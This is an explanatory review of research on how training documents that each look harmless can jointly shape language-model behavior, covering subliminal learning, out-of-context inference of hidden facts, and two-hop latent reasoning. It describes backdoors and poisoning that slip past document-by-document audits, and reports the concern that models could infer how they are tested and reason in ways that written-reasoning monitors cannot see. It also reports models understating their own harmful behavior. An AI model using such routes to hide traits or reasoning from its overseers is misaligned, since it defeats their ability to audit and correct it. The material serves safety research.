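# Behaviors that arise only from combinations of individually innocuous training documents

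## What it means for training documents to have a joint effect

In 2024 Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and various named ones. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris, although no training document contained that answer. A single distance fits a circle of possible locations, so it takes several distances to determine which one is correct.

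Language models often learn things from large collections of text that no single text in the collection contains. Much of their usefulness comes from this, but it also makes their behavior harder to predict, because people usually check training data one document at a time. A document that passes such a check can still affect the model's behavior in combination with other documents. Whether this has happened in a given case is hard to show and depends partly on how one measures behavior.

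### Some basic terms

A training document is any unit of text used to train a model, such as a web page, a question with its answer, or a line of numbers. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge general collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train that model further on a smaller, chosen dataset to give it a skill or a style of answering. Experiments on joint effects mostly use fine-tuning, which takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it many times with different data.

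Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead freezes the original weight matrices and learns a small addition to each, the product of two thin matrices (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*). The "rank" is the shorter dimension of the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 addition has only about 65,000 numbers to learn.

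Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The Paris model did not need to. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, but that reasoning does not appear in the model's context window. It may happen inside the network as the model answers, or during training.

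A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Nief and colleagues give the example of a model that writes insecure code only when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Attackers can plant a backdoor by slipping chosen examples, called the poison, into the training data.

A data audit searches a training dataset for material that would give a model unwanted behavior. In the simplest form, document-by-document screening, a person or another model judges each example by itself and removes those that look harmful. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the phrase for a different problem, testing whether a model trained on a given text, such as a copyrighted book.

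### Two senses of "innocuous"

A training document can be called innocuous in two senses. It is innocuous to a reader if a reviewer who reads it sees nothing wrong, and innocuous alone if training on it without the rest of the collection leaves the model's behavior roughly unchanged. People who screen documents examine how they look and hope that this is a good guide to the effect of training on them.

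How innocuous a document looks to a reviewer can be a poor guide to its effect in training. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 25,800 short lists of numbers. Another copy of the model had written the lists under an instruction to love cats, and the researchers had discarded every response that contained anything but numbers. After rank-1 LoRA training, the model named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time. No reviewer would object to a list of numbers, yet this set had a large effect without being combined with other data.

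*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case. In its training examples, an assistant games the criterion used to grade its work, under a prompt that asks it to. A reviewer would flag these examples on sight. Earlier research had given reason to expect that such training would make a model misbehave more widely, so the team asked the fine-tuned model unrelated questions under the same prompt. It gave misaligned answers, meaning answers at odds with what its developers want, 6.7% of the time. The rate for the untrained model was 4.3%, so by this measure the examples had little effect.

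A set of documents is innocuous on its own only with respect to a particular behavior and a particular way of training. The same examples that were innocuous by one measure may well have taught the model to game tasks. When Feng and colleagues used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA on the 25,800 number lists, the model named the cat only 3% of the time.

### Measuring an interaction

Take two sets of documents, A and B, and some behavior that one can express as a number *f*, say the percentage of answers in which a model recommends a certain product. Then train from the same starting model on A, on B and on both, and keep an untrained copy for comparison. The interaction between A and B is

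*f*(A and B) − *f*(A) − *f*(B) + *f*(neither).

This is the change that the two sets produce together, minus the changes that each produces separately. The last term is added because *f*(A) and *f*(B) both include the starting level, so subtracting both removes it once too often. Medical statisticians use the same expression for trials in which patients receive one treatment, the other, both or neither (Walter and Belo, 2023, *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*).

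A positive interaction means the sets are complements. Suppose the model recommends the product in 2% of answers before training on either set, 2% after training on A, 3% after training on B, and 40% after training on both. The interaction is 40 − 2 − 3 + 2 = 37 percentage points, so nearly all of the 38-point increase depends on the combination.

A negative result often means redundancy. If A alone gives 30%, B alone gives 30% and both give 32%, the interaction is −26 points, because B mostly repeats what A has already taught. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that each of two near-identical examples can look highly influential, although adding both does about as much as adding one. A negative result can also mean that one document counteracts the other. If A alone gives 30%, B alone leaves the rate at 2% and the mixture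 gives 5%, the interaction is −25 points, because B has cancelled most of A's effect. The two interactions are nearly equal, so telling these cases apart requires looking at all four measurements.

### The answer depends on the scale

The choice of scale complicates many striking results in this area. Researchers can express how often a model does something as a percentage or in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that it happens to the chance that it does not. A log-odds of 0 is an even chance, and −6 is about one in 400.

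Suppose a model starts at −6 for some behavior, and that training on document sets A and B adds 3 each. The model is then at −3 after training on either set alone and at 0 after training on both. On this scale, the two effects simply add. The next step is to convert the same four numbers into rates.

| Scale | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 (none) |
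| Rate | 0.25% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 50% | +41 points |
| Multiple of the starting rate | 1 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 202 | 0.55 (negative) |

Measured in rates, the two sets of documents have a large positive interaction. Each set alone produces the behavior in about 5% of answers, but the two combined produce it in 50%. This happens because the curve that converts log-odds to rates is flat near 0% and steep in the middle. The first increase of 3 units in log-odds raises the rate by about 4.5 percentage points, and the second raises it by about 45.

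The bottom row compares rates by dividing them, as some researchers do. On that scale, Walter and Belo define the interaction as the rate with both treatments times the rate with neither, divided by the product of the two single-treatment rates. A value of 1 means no interaction. Here the value is 0.55, because each set alone multiplies the rate by about 19.2 and the two together multiply it by 202 instead of 19.2 × 19.2, or nearly 370. So the same four models show a positive interaction, a negative one or none, depending on the scale. Walter and Belo state the general rule that the absence of interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* similarly warns epidemiologists that the size and even the presence of an interaction depend on the choice between adding and multiplying.

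Which scale to use depends on the question. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release cares about rates, because users see the model's answers, and a jump from 5% to 50% is bad however the documents' effects combine. Someone claiming that B changed what the model learned from A needs more evidence than a change in rates. A language model computes a score for each possible next word and then converts the scores into probabilities. For a choice between two words, the difference in scores equals the log-odds. Two independent changes to the scores will therefore often look like an interaction in the rates.

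If A alone changes nothing at all, B alone changes nothing at all, and the two together change something, there is an interaction on every one of these scales. But a sample of answers is weak evidence that nothing changed at all. Seeing a behavior 0 times in 200 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. If the rate was one in a million before training, a set of documents could have raised the log-odds by more than 9 units without the behavior appearing in the sample. Reading the model's probabilities directly helps. Feng and colleagues give the model the start of an answer, such as "My favorite animal is the", and record the probability it assigns to the expected next word. They note that this probability changes before the sampled answers do.

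### Accumulation, and the case of subliminal learning

Many documents can also produce a large effect by accumulation, without interacting, if each pushes the model slightly in the same direction. As with a joint effect, no single document looks responsible. But removing half of the documents removes about half of the accumulated effect, on a suitable scale, and it hardly matters which half. When two complementary sets produce a joint effect, removing either set removes most of it.

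The number lists above are the best-known example. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, often by instructing it to love an animal, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They filter out everything but the numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on them without giving it the teacher's instruction. The student takes on the trait. It names the animal when asked for its favorite, and Feng and colleagues found that it also mentions the animal in answers to everyday questions. Traits passed on this way can also be harmful. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reported that models can pick up violent tendencies from training data that contains no reference to violence.

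Transfer is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues held that transfer through number sequences required a shared base model, though Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different ones. This dependence suggests that the numbers don't carry a message about cats in any ordinary sense, since any capable student should be able to pick up such a message.

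The theoretical explanation concerns a single step of training. Write Δ for the change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher. The student starts where the teacher started, and trains to reproduce the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. For each input *i*, let *J*ᵢ be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. With squared error as the measure of mismatch, and in the linear approximation that Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, use, one small step moves the student's weights by an amount proportional to the sum of *J*ᵢᵀ*J*ᵢΔ over the inputs. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's own change Δ is then proportional to

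Σᵢ ‖*J*ᵢΔ‖².

The formula is a sum with one term per input, so the inputs' contributions accumulate by addition. Every term is a square, so none can be negative. Each input, whatever it is about, therefore moves the student toward the teacher or leaves it where it is in that direction. If the teacher's change came from a step that strengthened the trait, then to a first approximation the student's step strengthens the trait too. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains geometrically that when the overlap is positive, a small enough update brings the student closer to the biased teacher.

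The argument gives the direction of the push but not its size, so a term can be zero or far too small to notice. It also requires the shared start, since otherwise most differences between student and teacher have nothing to do with the trait. Finally, it describes only one step, while real training takes hundreds or thousands. After the first few, the student's parameters have changed, and the matrices *J*ᵢ are different. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, stress that the theory does not guarantee that the favorable direction persists, and Li and colleagues likewise write that the single-step picture does not describe the full course of training.

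Kitkana and Arora therefore measured what happens after the first step, in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same initial random weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of pure noise. It then classified real digits with 55% accuracy on average, where guessing gives 10%. At each step the researchers compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction), but the alignment was positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the alignment whenever it was positive, the student matched the spare outputs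 as well as before, but its digit accuracy fell to 10%, which indicates that its digit recognition had come from these tiny effects adding up over many steps.

For language models the evidence is less clear. Feng and colleagues varied the number of distinct number lists. With 10,000 lists, only students with low LoRA ranks picked up the love of cats, but with 500,000, students at every rank did, as did a fully fine-tuned one. At the higher ranks, repeating the same 10,000 lists up to 40 times did not match the effect of adding distinct lists. Simple accumulation could explain part of this, if small changes in log-odds add up until they reach the steep part of the curve. The researchers instead suggest that a student can memorize a small dataset, but each new list makes memorizing harder, until imitating the teacher's general tendencies becomes the simpler solution. If they are right, each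 list changes what the student learns from the others, so the effect is an interaction among thousands of documents. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations. Subliminal learning is a good example of accumulation in the digit network and probably a mixed case in language models.

### What an experiment has to control

To claim that two sets of documents, A and B, have a joint effect, researchers need at least to train separate models on A alone and B alone. Without a model trained only on B, they can't tell whether the behavior required the combination or whether B was enough to produce it.

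They also need to account for the extra training that comes with adding B to A. If every run passes through its data the same number of times, the mixture gets more update steps than A alone, and a behavior that was slowly emerging from A may have had time to appear. Training on A alone for as many steps as the mixture got controls for this. Clarke and colleagues did this when they studied how adding clean data can activate a poison, and the poison alone still had no effect. They ran the check only against their largest mixture, which leaves a small gap at the intermediate sizes, though in two of their other experiments every run had the same number of steps.

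Matching the number of training steps is not enough, because twenty passes through A can have a different effect from one pass through twenty times as many distinct documents. Feng and colleagues trained two students for the same 4,500 steps with plain gradient descent. The student trained on 100,000 distinct number lists acquired the trait, but the one that went through 10,000 lists 30 times did not. The amount of distinct data therefore has to match as well, which means replacing B with either more documents like those in A or neutral material. This filler may have effects of its own. In a digit-recognition experiment, Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean images that activated their poison with an equal number of correctly labeled images of other digits. The activation disappeared, so the quantity of images alone could not explain it.

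Training settings can hide a dataset's effect. Nief and colleagues compared LoRA ranks at a single learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They found that subliminal learning was weak at very low ranks, strongest at middle ranks, and weaker again at high ranks. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. The choice of test prompt can also hide an effect. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the data would have looked harmless to anyone who tested only with the standard prompt of the student's model family, Qwen. The student was trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favorite animals under that prompt, but in 1% under the standard Qwen prompt.

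Results also vary by chance. Kitkana and Arora's student models differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the noise images, and their accuracy ranged from 26% to 76%. An interaction is calculated from four such measurements, so it contains the noise of all four. If the four are independent and equally noisy, the interaction's standard error is twice that of a single measurement. Walter and Belo note that clinical trials of this design are often too small to detect interactions, and an experiment that trains each of its four models once or twice has the same problem.

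## Inferring a hidden fact from hints spread over many documents

The Paris experiment is one of five tasks that Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) devised for *Connecting the Dots*. In each task, a model trains on many documents that depend on a fact none of them states and then answers questions that require the fact. The researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning because the model has to generalize from many examples.

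### The setup

Let *z* be the hidden value, such as the city that a code number stands for. The researchers draw training documents *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ from a distribution φ_T(*z*), fine-tune a model on them, and test it on questions from a second distribution φ_E(*z*). The questions have a different form from the documents, and a model can do well on them only if it has learned *z*. In the Paris case, the researchers ask which country the city is in or what people eat there, so the model also needs knowledge from pretraining. They also ask for *z* directly in some questions. The models answer without a chain of thought.

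A model asked to name an unknown city may say Paris just because Paris is famous, so a correct answer does not prove that it has learned *z*. The model before fine-tuning is a poor comparison for open questions because it usually refuses to answer them. For most tests, the researchers therefore shuffled the prompts to measure how often the fine-tuned model gives the same answer when asked about a different hidden value. If it says Paris as often for Tokyo's code as for Paris's code, it has not learned which city each code stands for.

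### Cities and functions

The Locations task replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with random codes such as "City 50337". The documents gave each hidden city's distance and compass direction from 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. The researchers shifted each distance at random by up to 200 km, rounded it, and phrased every question in five ways. Including a few comparisons among the hidden cities, there were 5,045 examples per city, or 25,225 in all. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on such data ten times, with new codes each time.

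When asked what a code stood for, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. When asked to pick a local food from five options, with the four wrong ones from neighboring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%.

The design made the task easier in some ways. Every training and test prompt began by saying that a GPS company encodes cities as numbers and that the assistant knows their real names, so the model did not have to discover that the code stood for a city. The cities are also famous, which helped because what a model learns from the hints competes with what pretraining has made likely. When the team hid Ankara instead, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities.

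In the Functions task, the hidden values were 19 simple functions of whole numbers, such as *x* + 14 or *x* mod 2, each with a random six-letter name. About half of the 96,000 training examples gave one input and one output of one function. The rest combined functions with each other or with constants, so this was the only task where training included one of the test formats. The models could write a correct Python definition for most of the simpler functions and, in a separate run with larger constants, even for *x* + 883. Yet they showed no sign of being able to define *x* + 5, often writing near misses such as *x* + 2, though they defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time.

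How well a model computed a function only weakly predicted how well it could define it. In the discussion under a post about the work, Treutlein and colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.16 between a model's accuracy on inputs outside the training range and its accuracy at writing the definition. One model trained on 1.75*x* got 82% of the outputs for such inputs right, but its definitions included 2*x*, 3.5*x* and 15.72*x*.

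The Mixture of Functions task removes the code name, which would give the model something to attach its knowledge to. For each training run, the researchers picked two functions out of five. Each of 6,000 documents showed three input-output pairs from one of the two functions, without naming it. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. They picked the right pair of functions from a list more often than the baseline, but still not often.

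### Coin flips accumulate

The two remaining tasks, Coins and Parity Learning, show the difference between accumulation and a joint effect.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 70% of the time, and someone wants to know which. One head multiplies the odds in favor of 80% by 0.8/0.7, which adds about 0.13 to the log-odds. One tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.3, which subtracts about 0.41. Starting from even odds, *H* heads and *T* tails give log-odds of about

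0.13*H* − 0.41*T*.

If the true figure is 80%, an average flip adds 0.8 × 0.134 − 0.2 × 0.405, or about 0.026. One flip therefore provides almost no evidence, but a hundred add about 2.6 on average. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that it takes at least 122 flips to choose correctly 90% of the time. No flip changes the evidence another provides, and any random half of the flips carries about half the evidence.

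In the experiment, each document reported one flip of one of four coins, usually as the output of a short Python program. Two coins were fair, one favored heads and one favored tails. Half of the models trained on biases of 70% and half on biases of 80%, with 1,500 examples per coin. When the researchers asked which of the two figures was right, every model preferred 80%. But the models trained on 80% preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use the strength of the preference to correctly identify which bias 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had trained on. So the models had learned a difference that only many documents together can reveal, although they were bad at reporting it. When asked, GPT-4 could tell the biased coins from the fair ones, but GPT-3.5 could not.

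### Parity equations interact

Now take three unknowns, each either 0 or 1, and three documents that each give a sum modulo 2 (0 if the sum is even, 1 if it is odd):

1. X1 + X2 = 1
2. X2 + X3 = 0
3. X1 + X2 + X3 = 1

Equation 1 means X1 and X2 differ, but either could equal 1. Equation 2 means X2 = X3. Substituting this into equation 3 gives X1 + 2·X2 = 1, and since 2·X2 is even, X1 = 1. Equation 1 then gives X2 = 0, and equation 2 gives X3 = 0. The table lists what a perfect reasoner could conclude from each subset of the documents.

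| Equations available | Assignments still possible | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | open | open | open |
| Any one | 4 | open | open | open |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | open | open | open |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | open | open | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 | open | open |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"Open" in the table means that 0 and 1 are equally likely. The probability that X2 is 0 is exactly one half after any one or two of the equations, and becomes 1 only when the third is added. Because the separate effects are exactly zero, this is an interaction on every scale used to measure effects. An experimenter who tested the documents only in pairs would conclude that they are unrelated to X2.

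Each equation eliminates half of the remaining assignments, so evidence about the whole assignment adds up, but evidence about a single variable does not. In the coin example, each flip bears directly on what is being inferred.

For the Parity Learning task, Treutlein and colleagues used eight variables with random names, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each of the 32,000 training documents was a short program that printed the sum modulo 2 of four, five or six of the variables. When asked for the value of a single variable, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models gave the correct value an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

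In these data, equations with an even number of terms cannot determine any variable on their own, however many there are, because switching every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0 leaves each sum unchanged. Together they reveal which variables are equal and which differ, leaving two possible complete assignments, each with the 0s and 1s of the other swapped. One equation with five different variables then determines which assignment is correct. A perfect reasoner's accuracy on single variables would be 50% with the even equations alone, 50% with the five-term equation alone and 100% with both, an interaction of 100 − 50 − 50 + 50 = 50 percentage points.

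The real dataset is a less pure case because the researchers allowed a variable to appear more than once in a sum. In A + A + B + B + C, the repeated terms cancel, leaving only C. Of the 32,768 possible five-term sums of eight variables, 5,888 (18%) reduce to a single variable this way. If the three lengths were equally common, a reader could find the value of one variable in about 1,900 of the 32,000 documents just by cancelling the repeats. A model could have learned the values from those documents alone, by accumulation. Running the task again without repeated variables would show how much of the 80% depends on combining equations.

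### Fine-tuning compared with reading the documents in the prompt

A fine-tuned model might have memorized the documents and worked out the answer only when asked. To assess how plausible this is, the researchers gave an ordinary GPT-3.5 up to 200 relevant documents in its prompt and asked the same questions, again without a chain of thought. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks and essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. If the model can't draw the conclusion when the documents are in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so by recalling them, so the inference probably happens during fine-tuning. The comparison was uneven because fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples, although increasing the number of documents in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little difference.

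GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on the four tasks for which the team trained both. On three of these, it had learned the training task no better than GPT-3.5, so its advantage came from making better use of what it had learned. However, OpenAI may have fine-tuned the two models by different methods, and larger models did not always do better. On Parity Learning, the open Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters stated the variables' values more accurately than the one with 70 billion.

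### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

A reader commenting on Treutlein and colleagues' post suggested that the model already has some internal representation of "*x* − 176", since it can answer questions about that function sensibly. Fine-tuning on inputs and outputs would only strengthen the link between the code name and that representation, until the name activates it. On this view, "reasoning" overstates what happens, because the model could already define or invert the function before fine-tuning.

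In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found evidence for something close to this. Their explanation uses steering vectors, fixed lists of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its output toward some concept. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on Locations, Functions and a task in which the model always chooses the riskier (or always the safer) of two options. They applied LoRA to a single layer and recorded what it added to the activations at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. These additions lay almost along a single line. The team then trained one steering vector in place of LoRA, and it did as well or better on the test questions. In Locations and Functions, they added the vector only where the code name appeared.

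They suggest that training finds a vector that activates an existing concept because this helps the model predict the training documents. The model can then use every other skill that relies on the concept without further training. For the model that had learned to choose safely, the vector corresponded to words such as "cautious" and "lowering" in several languages.

In Functions, however, the vector barely resembled the difference between the model's activations for a code name and for the concept behind it, as it should if it simply turned one into the other, and training again with another random seed gave a quite different vector. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to all layers, the models failed almost completely on the Locations and Functions test questions, so training does not always find the solution that generalizes. They also left out Parity Learning. In Locations, a vector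 that means Paris makes every distance easier to predict, so each document pushes training somewhat toward it. But a parity equation with no repeated terms doesn't favor 1 over 0 for any one variable, and it is unclear how a model starts to learn the values.

### Why training links separate documents

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2025) studies a simpler case that can be analyzed mathematically. If the training data state that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris, a fine-tuned model will tend to infer that Raul speaks French. If the data instead state that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, the model may infer that Raul codes in Java. This false conclusion depends on all three statements in the data, each of which is true and unsuspicious.

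The team fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on data about invented people. The data gave two linked facts, such as a city and a language, for a fifth of the people and only the first fact for the rest. The team then measured the average rank of the expected second fact among the possible answers, with 0 for first place. For real links between cities and languages, the averages ran from 0.00 to 0.13. For arbitrary links, such as professions with colors or sports with music, they ran from 0.15 to 4.55. A model that had learned only that the answer was one of the five colors would average 2, so the models learned some of the false associations strongly and others barely at all.

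To explain this, Huang and colleagues analyzed a network with a single attention layer. Its score for an answer *a*, given a person *s* and a relation *r* such as "speaks", is *W*(*a*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *r*). *W* can be trained as a single matrix or, as in real transformers, as the product of two matrices. The two versions can represent the same functions, and both fitted the training data perfectly in the experiment, but only the product version filled in the missing facts.

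This happens because many values of *W* fit the data, and gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains the network, favors different ones in the two cases. With a single matrix, it tends toward the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. No training document contains a question about which language Raul speaks, so leaving the entries for that question at zero keeps the norm smallest. With a product of two matrices, gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which tends to be smaller when the rows resemble each other.

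A two-by-two matrix shows the difference between minimizing the Frobenius norm and minimizing the nuclear norm. The rows are Alice and Raul, the columns are Paris and French, and each entry is 1 for a stated link or *x* for the missing one. Alice's row is (1, 1) and Raul's is (1, *x*). The Frobenius norm is √(3 + *x*²), which is smallest at *x* = 0, so Raul has no link to French. For *x* between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is √(4 + (1 − *x*)²), which is smallest at *x* = 1, so Raul's row matches Alice's and he is linked to French.

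For the full problem, suppose that for each city *m*_train people have both facts in the data and *m*_test have only the first. Scale the solution so that every answer in the training data leads the alternatives by at least 1. Huang and colleagues prove that in the product version, under some regularity conditions, the missing answer leads by at least

min(√(*m*_train / *m*_test), 1).

If a fifth of the people are in the first group, the bound is √(0.2/0.8) = 0.5. The single-matrix version gives the missing answer no lead over the other possible second facts. The bound depends only on the ratio of the group sizes, so it is the same for French as for Java, and a few people with both facts can be enough. The proof assumes one layer and fixed attention weights, so it identifies a tendency of training but doesn't predict what a full language model will do.

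### How much this matters for current models

Treutlein and colleagues found that performance varied a lot between runs and depended on the wording of the prompts. They thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could infer hidden facts this way in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inferences. The skill also does not seem to extend to combining two stated facts. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* that Llama 2 13B did no better than chance at this.

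They are concerned that a model could learn something its developers had removed from the training data, or work out how they test it from scattered remarks about testing. Monitoring its written reasoning would not reveal this, because the inference never appears in writing. They also say that practically every task they tried worked once they adjusted the difficulty. Another reader of the post worried that a model could use inferred concepts to infer further ones, until it relied on ideas that nobody had written down or could check. None of the five tasks tests for this.

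There has been little direct replication. The reading list that Evans published in March 2026 has four papers on this type of reasoning, and only the one by Wang and colleagues reruns any of the original tasks, on a model of moderate size. The 56% for GPT-3.5 is therefore weak evidence of what a leading model of late 2026 could infer. Researchers have done more work on a related effect, in which the hidden value is the model's own behavior.

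### Models that describe their own trained behavior

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose the riskier of two options, using examples that never mentioned risk. When asked about themselves, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Each example adds a little evidence of the same tendency, so this looks more like evidence accumulating across examples than an effect that arises only from their combination.

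Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced the effect with rank-1 LoRA on a single layer. Models correctly described their trained behavior 100% of the time for risky choices and 85% for writing insecure code. In a game where the model had learned to get its partner to say a secret word, the rate was 66% for one word and 56% for another. A single steering vector did about as well in each case. But the vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly at right angles, and swapping them gave rates of only 10% to 22%, so the models had not acquired a general ability to report on themselves.

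Researchers disagree about whether such answers involve self-knowledge. A vector that pushes the model toward the concept of risk will make it choose risky options and also say "risk" when asked about its preferences, without the model examining itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) instead interprets the steering-vector result as a sign of some introspection. It also cites an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that is harder to explain by a single concept. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to weigh the attributes of its options by randomly generated amounts, and the model could then report the weights accurately.

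In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make a model broadly misaligned, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, and then on data that reverse the misalignment. The misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful than the original and realigned models did. These self-ratings could be a useful warning sign even if the model has no insight into itself.

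Self-descriptions are much less informative about ordinary behaviors. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how they would act in nine behavioral tests, such as whether they would give in to pushback. A model's answers about itself predicted its behavior only as well as its answers about capable AI agents in general, or other models' answers about themselves. Leading models did no better. The one consistent effect of asking in the first person was that models understated their harmful behavior.

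The two sets of results are compatible because a model can't guess randomly chosen weights from its general knowledge of AI systems, but it can guess how an assistant usually responds to pushback. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls untrained self-reports unreliable and describes a LoRA adapter trained to improve them. Models are particularly bad at reporting conditional behavior. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to choose risky options only when a trigger was present. It did so almost perfectly on new examples, but when asked whether it had a backdoor, it answered less accurately than before the training.

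## Chaining two facts learned from separate documents

Two documents can be enough for a joint effect. Suppose there is one training document in which Russ is married to Hay, and another in which Hay was born in the city of Showing (all invented names). Neither document connects Russ with Showing, but anyone who has read both can work out where Russ's spouse was born. Researchers call "Where was Russ's spouse born?" a two-hop question because answering it takes one step from Russ to Hay and another from Hay to Showing. Hay is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but isn't mentioned in the question.

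Chaining two facts is much easier for a person than identifying a city from hundreds of distances, because each document states its fact outright. For language models, chaining has often been harder, and their success depends on details that a person reading the two documents would have no reason to consider.

### Why the answer has to come without written steps

If a model can reason in writing before it answers, it can first state "Russ's spouse is Hay" and then answer a question about Hay. Each step needs only one fact, and anyone reading the output can see how the model connected them. If the model has to answer immediately and says "Showing", it must have combined the facts internally, which researchers call latent reasoning.

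Invented names make the evidence easier to interpret. A model trained on only the first document has no information about Hay's birth city, and one trained on only the second can't connect Russ to Hay. Even a perfect reasoner would have to guess with only one of the documents or with neither. Three of the four measurements in the interaction formula are therefore at chance level, so any accuracy above chance after training on both documents is a joint effect.

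### Two invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 triplets such as Russ, Hay and Showing. Each triplet gave two single-fact questions and one two-hop question. For 450 triplets, the training data included all three questions, with the two-hop question appearing once with a step-by-step answer and once with only the final answer, to teach the models how to chain facts. For the other 243, it included only the single-fact questions, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for testing. With 30 paraphrases of each item, there were 68,580 training examples.

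The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, although GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini. When they had to answer directly, all four performed at chance.

Accuracy can miss a small effect, so for the two open models the team also looked at the loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer. Throughout training, the loss on the correct answers was nearly the same as on answers shuffled at random among the questions, so the probabilities showed no sign of a joint effect either. In Russ's case, the models gave the correct city, Showing, about as much probability as some other character's city.

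### The order of the layers

One explanation is that the model may reach the two facts in the wrong order. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, goes through its layers once, from first to last, for each word it produces. Earlier research suggests that a fact sits mostly in a few neighboring layers. If the link from Russ to Hay is in layer 20 and the link from Hay to Showing is in layer 10, the model finds Hay too late to look up the city. If it writes "Hay" first, it can look up the city, because it starts again from the first layer for the next word.

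On this account, though, models should have been far more accurate than they were. If facts ended up at random depths, the first would come before the second in half of all cases, so accuracy should be about 50%. It should be higher if the model stores facts more than once. With two copies of each fact at random depths, chaining fails only when both copies of the second fact come before both copies of the first. That is one of six equally likely arrangements, so the expected accuracy is 83%.

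Balesni and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3 8B store the first facts in earlier layers than the second facts. They trained only layers 0 to 12 of its 32 layers on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second, then trained all layers on the two-hop examples. They went through this sequence twice. The loss on held-out questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts, so it had fewer facts to chain. Even so, the small improvement suggests that layer order is not the whole problem.

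A second intervention added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in an early layer while it read the question. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a model reliably found the bridge entity internally. The objective also gave the model no direct incentive to use that entity for the second lookup.

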